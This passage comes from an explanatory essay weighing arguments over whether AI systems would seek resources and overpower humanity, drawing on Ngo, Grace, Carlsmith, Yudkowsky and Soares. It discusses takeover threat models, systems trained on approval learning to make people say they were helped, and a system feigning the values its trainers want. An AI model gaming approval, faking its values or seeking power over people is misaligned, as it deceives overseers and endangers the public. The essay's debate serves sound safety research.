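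Ngo was less sure when a reader brought up Bostrom's example of an AI system that converts the solar system into computers to settle a mathematical question. He replied that the example skips over what it means to give a system a goal. He could increase his chance of getting a coffee by ordering ten, but he doesn't, and not necessarily because he wants to save money. He may just be thinking "get a coffee" rather than "make it as probable as possible that I have a coffee". If putting a cup on a table turned out to require world peace, he would leave the cup where it was. Ngo was uncertain whether AI systems would treat their goals this way by default, and the third premise depends heavily on the answer.

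### Would the aims conflict with ours?

Two aims can conflict without being opposites. Grace imagined one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, unless there was only enough energy for one of the projects. A system that wanted unlimited resources would eventually compete with people for some of them, whatever it planned to use them for.

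Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce goals that developers didn't intend. When people reward an AI system for answers they like, the system gets the same reward for helping them as for making them say that it helped. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that today's systems are learning to earn approval, and that a superintelligence could inherit messy, mistargeted goals from its earlier stages.

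Grace replied that an AI system's values may be good enough if they are close to human values. Humans differ in their values, and an AI system whose values fell within that range might be no worse than a human stranger. She compared values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but neural networks that learn from photographs produce faces with noses. People who try to write down human values may likewise leave out something essential that a network trained on many examples would include. Grace acknowledged that this argument fails if the system understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could then be almost anything.

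Carlsmith took up a similar point in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds to the 2025 book. Developers begin by training AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, so the systems need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This is a reason to doubt that their motivations will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Understanding honesty makes it easier to train a system to be honest, but it doesn't by itself motivate the system to be honest, since a confidence trickster understands honesty too.

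### Could the systems succeed?

Carlsmith takes the last premise seriously partly because computer hardware has advantages over the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second. An AI system can be as large as a warehouse, and copying it is far easier than copying a brain. His argument doesn't require one system to defeat everyone, since the combined power-seeking of many systems could be enough.

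Grace objected that a clever individual is not very powerful. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from the knowledge, tools and institutions people have built together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, working on it. So an AI system somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society in technology.

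She also thought that people would control much of what makes intelligence useful. AI systems may have no legal rights, and their owners may collect the pay for their work. People will also have powerful AI tools, which narrows the advantage of a system that acts independently. But Grace's best guess was that AI systems would be better than humans at learning from what humanity already knows and at coordinating with each other. Her objection is therefore strong against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but much weaker against a large population of systems that companies use throughout the economy.

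### Does the danger require one fixed goal?

Many of these objections are aimed at a system with a single, unchanging goal. One reply is that the danger doesn't require such a goal. In the 2026 LessWrong discussion, the participant who had distinguished relative from absolute coherence argued more simply that capable minds generally have values, in the sense of opinions about what things should be like. On this view, if a colony of ants lives next to something far more capable, the ants' opinions will probably not matter for long.

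People destroy anthills for different purposes, such as laying a road or planting a lawn, and each person has many other interests that don't fit together. If AI systems relate to humans in the same way, having numerous, changeable or context-dependent values won't make them much safer. This argument is compatible with the messy goals that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and with Carlsmith's definition of a planner, which doesn't require constant objectives.

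The argument still needs a substantive claim about values, because a spinning robot has no preferences about the garden. It also needs something like the third and fourth premises. Most anthills survive because nobody wants the ground they stand on, and some survive because the landowner likes ants. A critical review of Soares's post raised the second possibility for AI. A system could want to finish a long project and also want to act with integrity, as people can, and integrity could win whenever the two conflicted. Having several values makes this possible, but it doesn't determine which will be strongest.
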